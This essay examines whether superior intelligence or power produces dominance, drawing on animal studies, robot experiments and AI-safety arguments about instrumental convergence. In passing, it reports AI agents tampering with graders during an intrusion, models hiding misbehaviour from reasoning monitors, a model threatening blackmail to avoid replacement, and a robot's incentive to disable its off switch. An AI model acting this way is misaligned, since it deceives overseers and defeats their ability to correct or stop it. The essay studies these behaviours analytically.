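# Whether Greater Intelligence and Power Lead to Dominance When Agents Compete for Scarce Resources

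## What the question asks and how it can be tested

When animals, people or machines compete for scarce resources, one of them sometimes comes to dominate the others. Biologists have studied this for a century, starting with hens, and social scientists study it in people. Artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers ask about it too, because machines that outperformed people at most tasks might come to dominate them. Researchers in each field ask much the same thing, whether greater intelligence or power leads to dominance and whether it necessarily does.

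Suppose two robots share one charging station, and one of them finds the station sooner, plans further ahead and wastes less energy. When both batteries run low at the same moment, the more capable robot might drive in first every time, until the other turns away as soon as it sees its rival coming. It might also wait its turn, or get by on fewer visits. We can't tell which of these it will do just from knowing that it is more capable.

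Muñoz, Sempé and Drogoul ran a similar experiment in *Sharing a Charging Station in Collective Robotics*, with three real robots and one charging station in an L-shaped space of about 20 square metres. They considered letting the robots race for the station, follow a ranking fixed beforehand by the designer, or negotiate. They chose the race because it needed the fewest resources, but noted that the winner might not be the robot with the emptiest battery. Robots that looked only after their own supply crowded round the station and blocked it. The remedy was to have a robot leave and try again later if it could not see the station after a quick look. No robot had a designed advantage, so the experiment cannot show whether greater intelligence or power leads to dominance, but it does show that the outcome can depend heavily on the rule for access.

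### The terms

Intelligence here means skill at finding and carrying out ways to reach goals, whatever the goals are. Power is the range of outcomes an agent can bring about, including through resources, rights or position. Tarsney (2025) defines this more precisely in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, where an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. A robot that knows two routes to the charger has more power than a robot that knows only one of them, even if it never uses the second route.

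A capability advantage is a lead over another agent in intelligence, strength, resources or position. An agent often leads in one of these but not the others, so it matters which one the evidence is about. A resource is rival if one agent's use of it leaves less for others. For two robots that share a charger, charging time is rival, but a map of the building is not, because both can hold a copy. A rival resource is scarce when the agents together want more of it than there is.

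A dominance relationship is a stable pattern in which one of two agents presses its claim to contested resources and the other yields. The idea comes from research on animals. Strauss, Curley and colleagues (2022), in *The centennial of the pecking order*, trace the modern definition to Drews, who required repeated contests, a consistent winner, and a loser that backs down by default instead of escalating. Dominance describes a pair of agents, not one agent alone, so the same hen can dominate one neighbour and yield to another. A group's dominance hierarchy consists of all the dominance relationships among its members.

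Superior performance is one of several things that can be mistaken for dominance. In the simulations in *Cross-level Interactions Between Conflict Resolution and Survival Games*, agents competed for resources, and strategies that did worse in conflicts could do better at surviving when paired with the right foraging settings, so a robot could outlast its rival even if it lost every contest at the charger.

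An agent can also win a larger share of a resource through trade rather than dominance. Rappaport and Bettstetter, whose work Robohub presented, designed a market in which robots negotiate over who may recharge. *Market-based Coordination of Recharging Robots* applies the same idea to robots that would otherwise each grab what they can. The robot that buys the most charging time gets the largest share without any other robot backing down from a fight. The distinction is less clear if one robot owns the only charger. Biologists call that leverage, which is power from controlling something others cannot take by force, and Strauss and colleagues treat it as a source of power separate from dominance.

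Prestige is rank that others grant freely, usually for skill or knowledge, rather than under threat. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his co-author Francisco Gil-White drew this contrast for humans, and *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression* describes dominance and prestige as distinct, effective routes to high rank. However, *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* reports that neither kind of rank was associated with knowledge of the task at hand.

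Showing that the more intelligent agent ends up with more resources does not show that it is dominant. According to Strauss and colleagues, researchers in animal behaviour used access to food and success in mating as measures of dominance until studies found that aggression, mating and access to food often had little relation to one another.

### Four claims inside one question

People who argue over whether intelligence leads to dominance are often defending different claims:

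- The drive claim: intelligence brings with it a wish to dominate.
- The incentive claim: dominance is useful for most goals, so an agent has a reason to seek it even if it has no taste for it.
- The outcome claim: the more capable end up on top, whatever they want.
- The inevitability claim: no conditions prevent this.

The incentive claim can be true even when the drive claim is false. A robot whose only goal is to deliver mail has no interest in rank, but controlling the charger would help it deliver mail. Control would then be an instrumental goal, which is a goal an agent has only because it helps achieve another goal. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals share certain instrumental goals, such as survival and resources.

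An incentive to dominate doesn't guarantee that an agent will try to, or that it will succeed. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He therefore separates three claims: that something would help an agent reach its goals, that the agent will pursue it, and that the agent will pursue it to a catastrophic degree. People often argue for the first claim and then assume the others.

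More aggressive fruit flies are not necessarily more likely to become dominant. *Social hierarchy is established and maintained with distinct acts of aggression* describes contests between males from genetic lines that lunge at rivals often and males from lines that lunge less. Neither kind became dominant more often than chance would predict, and nearly all the lunging came after one male was already dominant.

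The outcome can also occur without any agent wanting it or gaining from it. In *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, Gomes and colleagues (2013) simulated five identical robots around a charger that held one at a time, and used an evolutionary algorithm to develop their controller. The score depended mostly on how many robots survived. In 10 of 30 runs of the standard algorithm, the robots came close to the maximum score by sharing the charger. Another 10 runs produced no workable solution. In one pattern among the poor runs, a robot found the charger and stayed there until the end while the other four ran out of energy. The controller had no goal of dominating other robots, and the score penalised this result. This was a monopoly rather than dominance in the strict sense, because there were no repeated contests. But if one robot had a slightly faster motor, it would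 probably be the survivor more often than the others, which would be enough to support the outcome claim.

Finally, the outcome claim could be right as a general tendency even if the inevitability claim is wrong. In *Time-Ordered Ad-hoc Resource Sharing for Independent Robotic Agents* (2024), two real robots repeatedly requested the same spot for half an hour, and a reservation system assigned their turns. A robot gains nothing by pushing under such a system. But the system works only while the robots obey it, and the inevitability claim is largely about whether a far more capable agent would keep obeying.

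The four claims are not fully independent. The inevitability claim implies the outcome claim, because if nothing can prevent more capable agents from ending up on top, then they do end up there. It doesn't imply the drive claim, because competition might sort agents by ability even if none of them cared about rank.

### Absolute and relative power

An agent's absolute power is what it can bring about, and its relative power is how that compares with what another agent can bring about. A robot that learns a shorter route to the charger gains absolute power without reducing what its rival can do. Most arguments that intelligent agents will seek power are about absolute power. Dominance is relative, so these arguments need a further step to support conclusions about it.

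Agents that want the same resource have a reason to outrank one another when they are rivals for it, meaning that there is too little to supply them all. The charging station used by Muñoz and colleagues illustrates this. One minute of charging gave a robot about five minutes of running, so each robot needed the station for roughly a sixth of its time, and three robots left it free about half the time. Ignoring docking time, six robots could all stay charged if they timed their turns well, and none would need to outrank another. With a seventh robot, there would no longer be enough charging time for all of them, so any robot that kept itself fully supplied would do so at another's expense.

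Scarcity depends on what the agents want as well as on the supply. The figure of seven would change if someone built a second charger. It could also change with the robots' goals, since a robot with a use for unlimited energy would make the station scarce with only one companion.

Power can be rival, meaning that one agent having more leaves others with less, but it isn't always. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like the same toppings and are so deferential that any one of them could change the order just by suggesting something else. Each has complete power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. Once agents want different things and will not defer, one can secure its preferred outcome only if the others lack the power to stop it. Seeking power then means, at least in part, taking it from others. Tarsney leaves open exactly when this happens.

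Edouard Harris, writing on the AI Alignment Forum, found a similar effect in a simulation of two agents with unrelated goals moving around a grid. Their instrumental goals conflicted more when he forbade them to occupy the same square, so that only one agent could use each square at a time.

### What counts as evidence

Suppose two agents compete and one has a known advantage. Let *p* be the chance that the more capable agent becomes dominant and *q* the chance that the less capable one does. The remainder, 1 − *p* − *q*, is the chance that no dominance relationship forms. If *p* is 0.10 and *q* is 0.01, the more capable agent is dominant in about 91% of the pairs where dominance forms, but no dominance forms in 89 of every 100 pairs. The outcome claim requires *p* to be high, not just greater than *q*. The inevitability claim requires *p* to equal 1 under every condition, so a single sound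 counterexample refutes it.

Two tests follow, one for whether an advantage is necessary for dominance and one for whether it is sufficient.

If hierarchies form among equals, dominance does not require an advantage in intelligence or power. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained 300 groups of six agents by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method in which rewarded actions become more frequent. All the agents ran the same algorithm. They met in pairs, and each agent either pressed its claim or yielded. Both did worst if both pressed. The researchers counted one agent as dominant over another when its rate of pressing was more than 55 percentage points higher. Stable hierarchies formed, and the 300 groups produced 248 different ones. Six agents can be ranked in 720 ways, and 300 rankings drawn at random would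 include about 245 different ones, so it looks very much as if luck decided which agents became dominant.

An advantage is not sufficient for dominance if an agent can have it and still not dominate. *Low-rank Gallus gallus domesticus chicks are better at transitive inference reasoning* describes such a case. Transitive inference is working out that A outranks C because A outranks B and B outranks C. The researchers ranked the chicks by who pecked whom in their first 15 minutes together, and the low-ranking chicks were the better reasoners. Reasoning may still help a chick rise in rank, but an edge in reasoning was not enough to put one on top.

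Some advantages do decide which animal becomes dominant, at least in simple surroundings. *Brain transcriptomics of agonistic behaviour in the weakly electric fish Gymnotus omarorum* reports on four pairs of male fish in a bare tank. The larger fish won every time, within eight minutes, and stayed dominant for the rest of the 36-hour recording. This result concerns body size rather than intelligence, and the sample is small. If size made no difference, the larger fish would still win all four contests about one time in sixteen.

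These results can all be right. Strauss and colleagues conclude that rank in animals depends on individual traits, chance and social context. An animal that has just won is more likely to win its next contest, so an early lead can grow whether it came from skill or luck.

An advantage in intelligence or power may be neither necessary nor sufficient for dominance and still make dominance much more likely. Smoking, for example, is neither necessary nor sufficient for lung cancer, but it causes most cases. Measuring how much an advantage raises the odds of dominance requires many contests between agents whose abilities are known beforehand.

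### The two camps, and what a singularity would change

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun deny the drive claim. They argue that evolution produced the urge to dominate and that a machine need not share it. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom defend something close to the incentive claim, arguing that almost any goal gives an agent reason to gather resources and power. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot told to fetch coffee has reason to stay switched on because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off. Both views could be right without settling whether the more intelligent and powerful agent would end up dominant.

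A technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which machines improve themselves so fast that they far surpass humans, would change how large the gap in ability between competitors is and how quickly it opens. The size matters because most of the evidence comes from rivals of fairly similar ability, such as hens competing with hens or copies of one program competing with each other. Tarsney argues that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-total control than about agents in a world of many powers, where even the strongest cannot hope for it. A large enough gap might give machines that chance.

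How fast a gap opens matters because restraints on a stronger party, such as alliances among the weaker ones or a reservation system at the charger, take time to set up. If the gap opened over decades, people could revise the rules as it grew, but if it opened in a few weeks, they would probably have to rely on the rules already in place.

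## The argument that the urge to dominate is a product of evolution

Most of the intelligent creatures we know also compete for rank, so it is tempting to think that intelligence and the wish to dominate belong together. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks this mistakes a fact about our own species for a fact about intelligence. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015) he complained that stories of machine takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto the idea of intelligence. Zador and LeCun made much the same case in 2019 in *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, an article for Scientific American. The argument goes roughly like this:

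1. Intelligence is a means of reaching goals. It doesn't supply the goals.
2. Among our primate ancestors, natural selection favoured both intelligence and a drive to dominate, because both helped their owners leave offspring. That is why people tend to have both.
3. Machines did not go through natural selection. Engineers built them, and can point their intelligence at other goals.
4. So an intelligent machine need not have any wish to dominate.

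Zador and LeCun compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal win fights but don't make it want to fight. In a later piece that ArtsJournal excerpted as *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, Pinker describes intelligence and the will to power as two traits that happened to occur together in *Homo sapiens*.

One kind of intelligent agent that lacks the drive to dominate is enough to show that intelligence can exist without it. Zador and LeCun suggest female elephants. Pinker suggests women, but that example is shaky because women are also products of natural selection, and having a weaker drive does not mean having none. Chess programs are a stronger example. They play far better than any human, yet, as the philosopher Maarten Boudry observes in his March 2026 essay *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, none resists being switched off when it is about to deliver checkmate.

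This refutes the claim that intelligence always brings a drive to dominate, but it does not show that machines will lack the drive. They might acquire it without natural selection, just as aeroplanes fly without having evolved.

Zador and LeCun's argument also doesn't refute the incentive claim or the outcome claim. A machine with no desire for rank might still push people aside because its task required it, or might simply outcompete them. Their premises therefore don't support their conclusion that robots will remain under human command even in the worst case. Their claim that intelligence can serve whatever goals we set for it also assumes that developers can reliably give a machine the goals they intend.

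Another reason Pinker wasn't worried in 2015 was that he thought AI was progressing so slowly that people would have plenty of time to add safeguards at each stage. Progress since then has been much faster than he expected, so this reason is now much weaker, but his point about goals doesn't depend on it.

### Natural selection without biology

Even if machines did not evolve in the past, they might do so from now on. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection could become a dominant force in AI development. He relies on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated:

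- Variation: individuals differ in their traits.
- Inheritance: later individuals resemble earlier ones. Hendrycks calls this retention, because one version can resemble the last without anything giving birth.
- Differences in copying: some variants spread faster than others.

Nothing here mentions genes. The Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait changes from one generation to the next, doesn't mention them either:

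Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) / w̄ + E(*w* Δ*z*) / w̄

Here *z* is how much of the trait an individual has, *w* is the number of copies it leaves, and a bar marks an average over the population. The first term is the effect of selection, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term covers changes made during copying, such as when an engineer edits the trait out of the next version.

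Suppose half of 100 software agents will bend a rule when it suits them. If each rule-bender leaves 1.2 copies on average and each rule-follower leaves one, then w̄ is 1.1 and the covariance is 0.05. The share of rule-benders therefore rises by 0.05 / 1.1, from 50% to about 54.5%. After ten rounds it is about 86%, even though nobody designed the agents to bend rules more often and no agent tried to spread.

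Hendrycks expects competition between companies, and between militaries, to produce this sort of result. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has every option a law-abiding agent has, and more, so it will tend to do better and other firms will copy it. An agent that is hard to switch off will tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off, whether or not it wants to survive. An agent that gains influence and resources can do more for its owner, which makes people more likely to adopt it. Software generations can also be very short, so machines might change as much in one year as animals would in thousands.

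He calls the resulting agents selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that spread their own information, often at others' expense. He says that even a system that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. This definition is very broad, and selfishness in this sense can spread without dominance. For example, a chatbot that wins users by flattering them takes business from a more honest rival without the two ever meeting or either one backing down.

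Hendrycks supports the power-seeking part of his argument, which is the part relevant to dominance, mostly with reasoning rather than cases. His historical evidence is about transparency. AI moved from programs such as the chess computer Deep Blue, whose rules people could inspect, to systems that learn for themselves and that people understand much less well. This is decent evidence that competition reduces transparency, but it provides little evidence on whether competition produces a drive for power.

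### Domestication

Boudry and his fellow philosopher Simon Friederich replied to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024). They accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but object that dogs do too. Boudry explains in *The Selfish Machine* (2025) that dogs vary, inherit traits and differ in how many puppies they have, but people decide which dogs breed, and for most breeds they have chosen the gentle ones. A dog that attacks a person usually has no more offspring. Selection tends to produce selfishness only when it is blind, meaning that nobody does the choosing.

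The Price equation leads to the same conclusion. Whether a trait spreads depends on who does the copying and what they are looking for. If customers complain about the rule-benders in the example and developers withdraw them, so that they leave 0.8 copies instead of 1.2, their share falls from 50% to about 10% in ten rounds.

Biologists call an animal domesticated when humans control its reproduction, and Boudry argues that AI systems are domesticated by that standard. When a chatbot encourages suicide or tells a journalist to leave his wife, the company that makes it rushes to change it. Some evidence suggests that this kind of breeding can work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, a team at OpenAI added a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and fairness to a model's ordinary training. The model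 improved on 44 of 53 tests of things like deception and flattery, and later attempts to train it to behave badly had less effect.

But breeders can choose only among traits they can see. Boudry quotes Darwin's remark that man can act only on "external and visible characters", though he uses it to make a different point. If developers keep the models that look docile, they may get models that are docile or models that are good at appearing docile. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised models for misbehaviour that showed up in their written reasoning. Under strong enough pressure, the models kept misbehaving but hid it. This seems to me the most serious gap in the comparison with dogs, because a dog can't do much to hide that it bites.

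Boudry's case that markets will breed safe machines rests on aviation and nuclear power, two competitive industries that became safer over time. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to its bankruptcy. But airline passengers are on board when a plane crashes, so they have good reason to prefer a careful airline. A firm that buys a ruthless negotiating agent may be happy with it, because the harm falls on other people. Boudry is surely right that no government wants a weapon that turns on its makers, but governments may well want one that is ruthless towards everybody else. He mentions Rottweilers, which people bred to be aggressive towards other animals but not towards their owners. It is an open question whether developers could keep that distinction in a very capable machine.

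Brennan and colleagues model how much the outcome of selection depends on what the breeder rewards. Copies of an agent either complete a task or follow a rule of conduct, and only the copies that take the action the environment rewards in that generation reproduce. If the environment rewards the task 80% of the time and following the rule 20%, the population grows fastest in the long run when 80% of copies do the task and 20% follow the rule. A population that always does the task dies out the first time the environment rewards following the rule. But in a training environment that rewards only the task, agents that always do the task do best, and every round of such training undoes some of what the agents had learned from people.

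### Who copies AI systems, and what could change

Today's AI models clearly show variation and inheritance. Several companies offer competing models, and each new model reuses data, designs or code from earlier ones. Some models are also copied more than others, since popular ones attract more users, investment and imitators. For now, people do most of the selecting. Developers decide what to train and release, customers decide what to pay for, and regulators forbid some things. They favor models that score well on tests, cost little, behave pleasantly and avoid scandal. This selection does little to directly reward a model for making people yield, although trading and warfare may be exceptions.

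Boudry concedes that AI would evolve very differently if people stopped choosing which systems get copied. The extreme case is computer scientist Pedro Domingos's imagined Robotic Park, a walled factory where millions of robots fight for control and the winners build more of themselves. Boudry agrees that this could breed a lust for dominance. In his HumanProgress essay, he says the more likely accident is that AI systems go feral, as domestic animals sometimes do, by escaping human control and replicating on their own. He thinks self-replicating AI should probably be banned.

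People could also lose control without any AI escaping. Hendrycks points out that if AI systems develop their successors, people lose influence over what the new systems are like. In early 2025, Boudry offered the reassurance that GPT-4 was not creating GPT-5 by itself, but that reassurance is weaker now. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, reports that the safety laboratory Apollo Research wants governments to receive reports on how much of AI development companies have automated. California's governor has listed a cap on the speed of automated research as a possible future measure, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 462*. If a person approves each release but other models did the designing and testing, it is not obvious that the person is still the breeder in any useful sense.

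Removing people from the training process does not by itself make models compete to survive, though. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let a small language model (a program trained to predict text) score its own answers during training, without any criteria. Sixty runs produced 60 somewhat different characters, including a party loyalist, a lover of the universe and one that produced hyphenated nonsense. These models had no rivals and nothing to compete for. For selection to favour dominance, agents would also have to compete for something scarce, and the winners would have to leave more copies of themselves.

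### Selection inside training

Selection also happens within a single model during reinforcement learning, because training strengthens the habits that lead to high-scoring attempts. Habits compete for influence over the model's behaviour much as variants compete in a population, and people never look at most of the attempts.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. They checked it against several models and training methods. One of its predictions is that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. A reward-seeking model aims to satisfy whatever produces its reward,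 such as the program that grades it, rather than to do the task.

Variety in training would help reward seekers. Suppose training covers 1,000 kinds of task. A trick that suits only one kind helps in about one of every 1,000 attempts, while the habit of working out what the grader rewards can help in all of them. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward seeking can start out very rare and still win if the training is varied enough.

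Traits can also spread without earning any reward themselves. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulated learner whose reward depended on the quality of its actions. The actions also had a second trait that was correlated with quality but earned no reward itself. This trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative, and the Price equation closely matched both changes. So a domineering manner could spread through training if it accompanied success, even if no grader rewarded it.

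How far this happens in real models is unclear. Apollo Research and OpenAI taught copies of OpenAI's model o3, taken from different stages of training, that their grader favored one thing and their users or developers another. Copies from later stages followed the grader's preference more often. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. This suggests that this kind of training doesn't automatically produce reward seeking, though one failed replication on a different model doesn't overturn the original result.

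An agent can seek reward without seeking dominance, because a high score need not come at anyone's expense. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of them faulty or easy to cheat on. The model became an enthusiastic cheat. But it still refused to help with a terrorist plot or to "go rogue" and escape onto the internet, unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible.

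That exception means a reward seeker might pursue power whenever power seems to earn the score. Brennan and colleagues recount that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents separate cybersecurity tasks, and some 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face's systems. Investigators found that much of the agents' activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Booth, in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, describes recent incidents of this kind as cheating on tests rather than attempts at world domination. That description fits the incentive claim better than the drive claim.

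### What machines learn from human text

Boudry remarks that dogs still bite because breeders never entirely removed the traits they inherited from wolves. Machines have no such inheritance, but language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, which is full of rivalry, threats and ambition. A model could pick up competitive behaviour from this writing without evolving it. Neither Pinker nor Zador and LeCun address this possibility in these essays.

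Models seem to absorb whole human characters. Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure computer code, and it became nasty in general. It recommended theft and violence as ways to make money and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. In a follow-up, a model trained to use 19th-century names for birds also expressed 19th-century views about women. The added training didn't include these opinions, so they presumably came from the text the models had learned from earlier.

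Boudry accepts part of this. He discusses a test in which Claude, playing an email agent at a fictional company, threatened to expose an executive's affair unless he called off its replacement. He thinks the model was continuing a story in which every detail pointed towards blackmail, and that it had no real wish to survive. That may be right, but a threat can make an executive give in whether or not it comes from a real desire. Boudry says that role-play that works like deception is reason enough not to give today's agents free access to email and bank accounts.

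The distinction between a role and a drive matters more when contests are repeated. A dominance relationship needs one side to press its claim consistently, which a character that appears in one conversation and vanishes in the next would not do. Training could make such a character more stable, however. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes rich-get-richer dynamics, in which reinforcement learning tends to most strengthen the habits that are already common when it begins. Human writing also contains plenty of deference, sharing and turn-taking, so the same process could just as well entrench a habit of yielding.

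## The argument that almost any goal gives a reason to seek power

A machine with no liking for rank could still try to gain control, because control is useful. This is the incentive claim, and Omohundro gave the best-known early version of it in 2008 under the name "basic AI drives". Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, illustrate his reasoning with a machine that always does whatever it predicts will lead to the most paperclips. There would be fewer paperclips if someone destroyed the machine or gave it a different goal, so it has a reason to protect itself and to resist having its goal changed. More matter and energy would mean more paperclips, so it also has a reason to gather them. The same reasoning would work for a great many other goals.

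Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis in 2012. He lists five things that would help with a wide range of goals: staying in existence, keeping the same goals, thinking better, having better technology and having more resources. He pairs this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal. Gallow explains in *Instrumental Divergence* that, although orthogonality is a reason for humility about what a very intelligent machine would want, convergence is supposed to let us predict a fair amount about what it would do to get it.

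Pinker, Zador and LeCun accept something very close to orthogonality, since their own argument assumes that intelligence doesn't supply goals. They disagree with Omohundro and Bostrom about what follows from it.

### The coffee robot

Russell's robot has one goal, to fetch the coffee. He gives no numbers, but suppose that delivering the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, failing is worth 0, and there is a 1% chance that a person will switch it off on the way. If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.99. If it disables the switch, its expected score is 1. So it will disable the switch if it can, unless its objective penalizes doing so by more than 0.01.

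More generally, if *p* is the chance of an interruption and *c* is the penalty the robot's objective assigns to preventing it, the robot will prevent the interruption whenever *p* is greater than *c*. It does so without fearing death or wanting to be in charge. In Russell's own version, the robot's button disables the human instead of the switch, but the calculation is the same.

Russell says the result holds however small the chance *p* of an interruption is. That is true in his example, where pressing the button has no downside for the robot. If pressing it has any downside, the robot leaves people alone when *p* is small enough. So most of the disagreement is about which downsides a real machine would face, and whether its designers would remember to include them.

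### What LeCun and Zador replied

Russell posted this example in 2019 in a public discussion of LeCun and Zador's article, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the exchange. LeCun first replied that the robot's interest in survival ends when the coffee arrives, after which anyone can turn it off.

This is right for a single cup. But suppose the robot's job is to bring one coffee every day for a year, with the same 1% chance each day that someone switches it off for good. It would deliver about 96 coffees on average. Disabling the switch on the first morning raises that to 365, so the penalty needed to deter it rises from one hundredth of a coffee to about 269 coffees. Long or open-ended tasks give a machine much more reason to protect itself than short ones do, and people are likely to want machines for both.

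LeCun's main reply was that designers would put safeguards in the objective. He said they would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave them out, and compared doing so to building cars without brakes. He said that if a safeguard failed, designers could add new terms to the objective, much as societies correct people's behaviour with education and laws. In the single-cup example, any penalty above 0.01 is enough, and a designer who knows about the switch can easily add one.

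It is harder to do this for everything the robot might damage or disable. Richard Mallah, another participant, objected that there are too many exceptions to write into an objective one at a time, and that companies have strong reasons to sell a system before they have got it right. Russell cited Facebook, which had once chosen what to show people by maximising clicks, as proof that capable people do give powerful systems the wrong objective. LeCun had already raised the same case as an example of a company noticing a bad objective and replacing it.

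I think both of them are right about Facebook. It shows that designers make this mistake and can correct it, as long as the system doesn't stop them. But a machine that acts like the coffee robot would have a reason to stop them, so they have to correct the mistake before the machine can resist.

LeCun also argued that instrumental goals are much weaker drives than built-in ones. His evidence was that non-social animals such as orangutans don't try to dominate. But an animal that lives mostly alone has few rivals and little to gain from outranking them, so the incentive claim doesn't predict that it would seek much dominance. And in the coffee example, the strength of the instrumental goal depends on the final goal. It is worth 0.01 coffees when the goal is one cup and 269 coffees when the goal is a year of them. LeCun could still be right about machines that learn habits instead of calculating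 the best action, because a habit that training rewarded directly may well be stronger than a plan the machine has to work out.

Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they will retaliate. Suppose that disabling the switch removes the 1% risk but creates a 5% chance that someone notices and stops the robot. Its expected score falls from 0.99 to 0.95, so it should leave the switch alone. This seems to me the best of the replies because it works even if nobody designs the objective well, but it requires that people be able to retaliate. If the robot becomes capable enough to bring that 5% below 1%, it should disable the switch, so the threat of retaliation restrains a machine less as it becomes more capable.

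Zador anticipated this, saying that a robot with nothing to fear from people would have endless other ways to protect itself, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things safety researchers are trying to avoid. People would have lost control of such a robot even if it never killed anyone.

LeCun also proposed building specialised machines to neutralise any that went wrong. He expected these to win because specialised machines beat general ones. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist moderating the discussion, inferred that Russell worried these guards would carry weapons and might have faulty objectives of their own. LeCun replied that they would be more like police, with authority only over other machines. He also argued that nobody in 2019 had a good design for an autonomous machine that could come up with new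 strategies in the real world, so they were all "arguing about the sex of angels". That argument is now out of date, because the OpenAI agents that took part in the Hugging Face intrusion did roughly what LeCun said no machine could do.

Bengio thought the dispute was mainly about whether people can handle the gap between the objectives they give machines and what they want. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success and that Russell would not. He also worried that somebody greedy or careless would release a dangerous system even if others knew how to build a safe one. He concluded that no person, company or machine should have too much power.

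### Counting outcomes

The example of one invented robot doesn't show what holds for most goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove something more general. They used Markov decision processes, a standard way to describe an agent's situation in reinforcement learning. A Markov decision process has a set of states, each with a reward, and the agent's actions move it from one state to another. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible, usually with later rewards counting for less.

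A small example illustrates the idea behind their theorems. Suppose an agent comes to a fork where the left path leads to one final outcome and the right path leads to a choice of two. We don't know what the agent wants, so we treat every ranking of the three outcomes as equally likely. There are six possible rankings, and in four of them the agent's favourite outcome is on the right. So there is a two-in-three chance that the agent should go right.

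Turner and colleagues' proof works by swapping rewards between states. If an arrangement of rewards makes left the better choice, exchanging the reward on the left with one on the right makes right better. Each arrangement that favours left therefore has its own counterpart that favours right, so arrangements favouring left can never outnumber those favouring right. Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour an action when, among all the ways of shuffling the same rewards between states, at least as many favour that action as favour the alternative.

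This matters for survival because researchers usually represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave. If the agent could instead settle permanently in any of 999 other states, shutdown is the best option for only one in 1,000 goals picked this way. Turner and colleagues apply the result to the video game Pac-Man. With random rewards in place of the game's scoring system, avoiding the ghosts is still best under most reward functions for an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward, because it can end up in many more states alive than dead.

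They also define a measure of power. For a state *s*, it is

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for already being in *s*, because the agent can't change it. E is an average over the goals the agent might have. The discount rate γ sets how much future rewards count, and the fraction in front turns a total into something like an average per step.

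If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in the shutdown state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can stay in whichever of two states it prefers has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With *n* states to choose from, its power is *n* / (*n* + 1).

Going from one option to two adds about 0.17, but going from 99 options to 999 adds only 0.009. An agent like this would usually take extra options if doing so required no sacrifice, but once it had plenty, it would sacrifice very little for more. So a theorem about which option most goals favour doesn't establish how much an agent would sacrifice for that option, or how much harm it would do to get it.

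The theorems also cover only optimal policies, and real systems are rarely optimal. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli partly addressed this in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which extends the results to many other ways of making decisions, including any that depend only on the expected utility of outcomes. Another limit is that the theorems treat goals as if they were shuffled at random, whereas developers choose objectives on purpose. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at other agents' expense, which is the claim that bears most directly on dominance. They write that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why seeking power disempowers others.

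### Resources that somebody else is using

Benson-Tilsen and Soares address that question more directly. They divide the world into regions where an agent can spend resources and sometimes gain them, and consider an agent that doesn't care what happens in one region, perhaps the one where people live. They prove that if the agent can extract resources there at a net gain, and those resources would let it do better elsewhere, then every optimal strategy takes something from that region. The same is true if the agent cares a little about the region, unless it cares more than the resources are worth to it elsewhere. This condition is a more general form of the coffee robot's 0.01.

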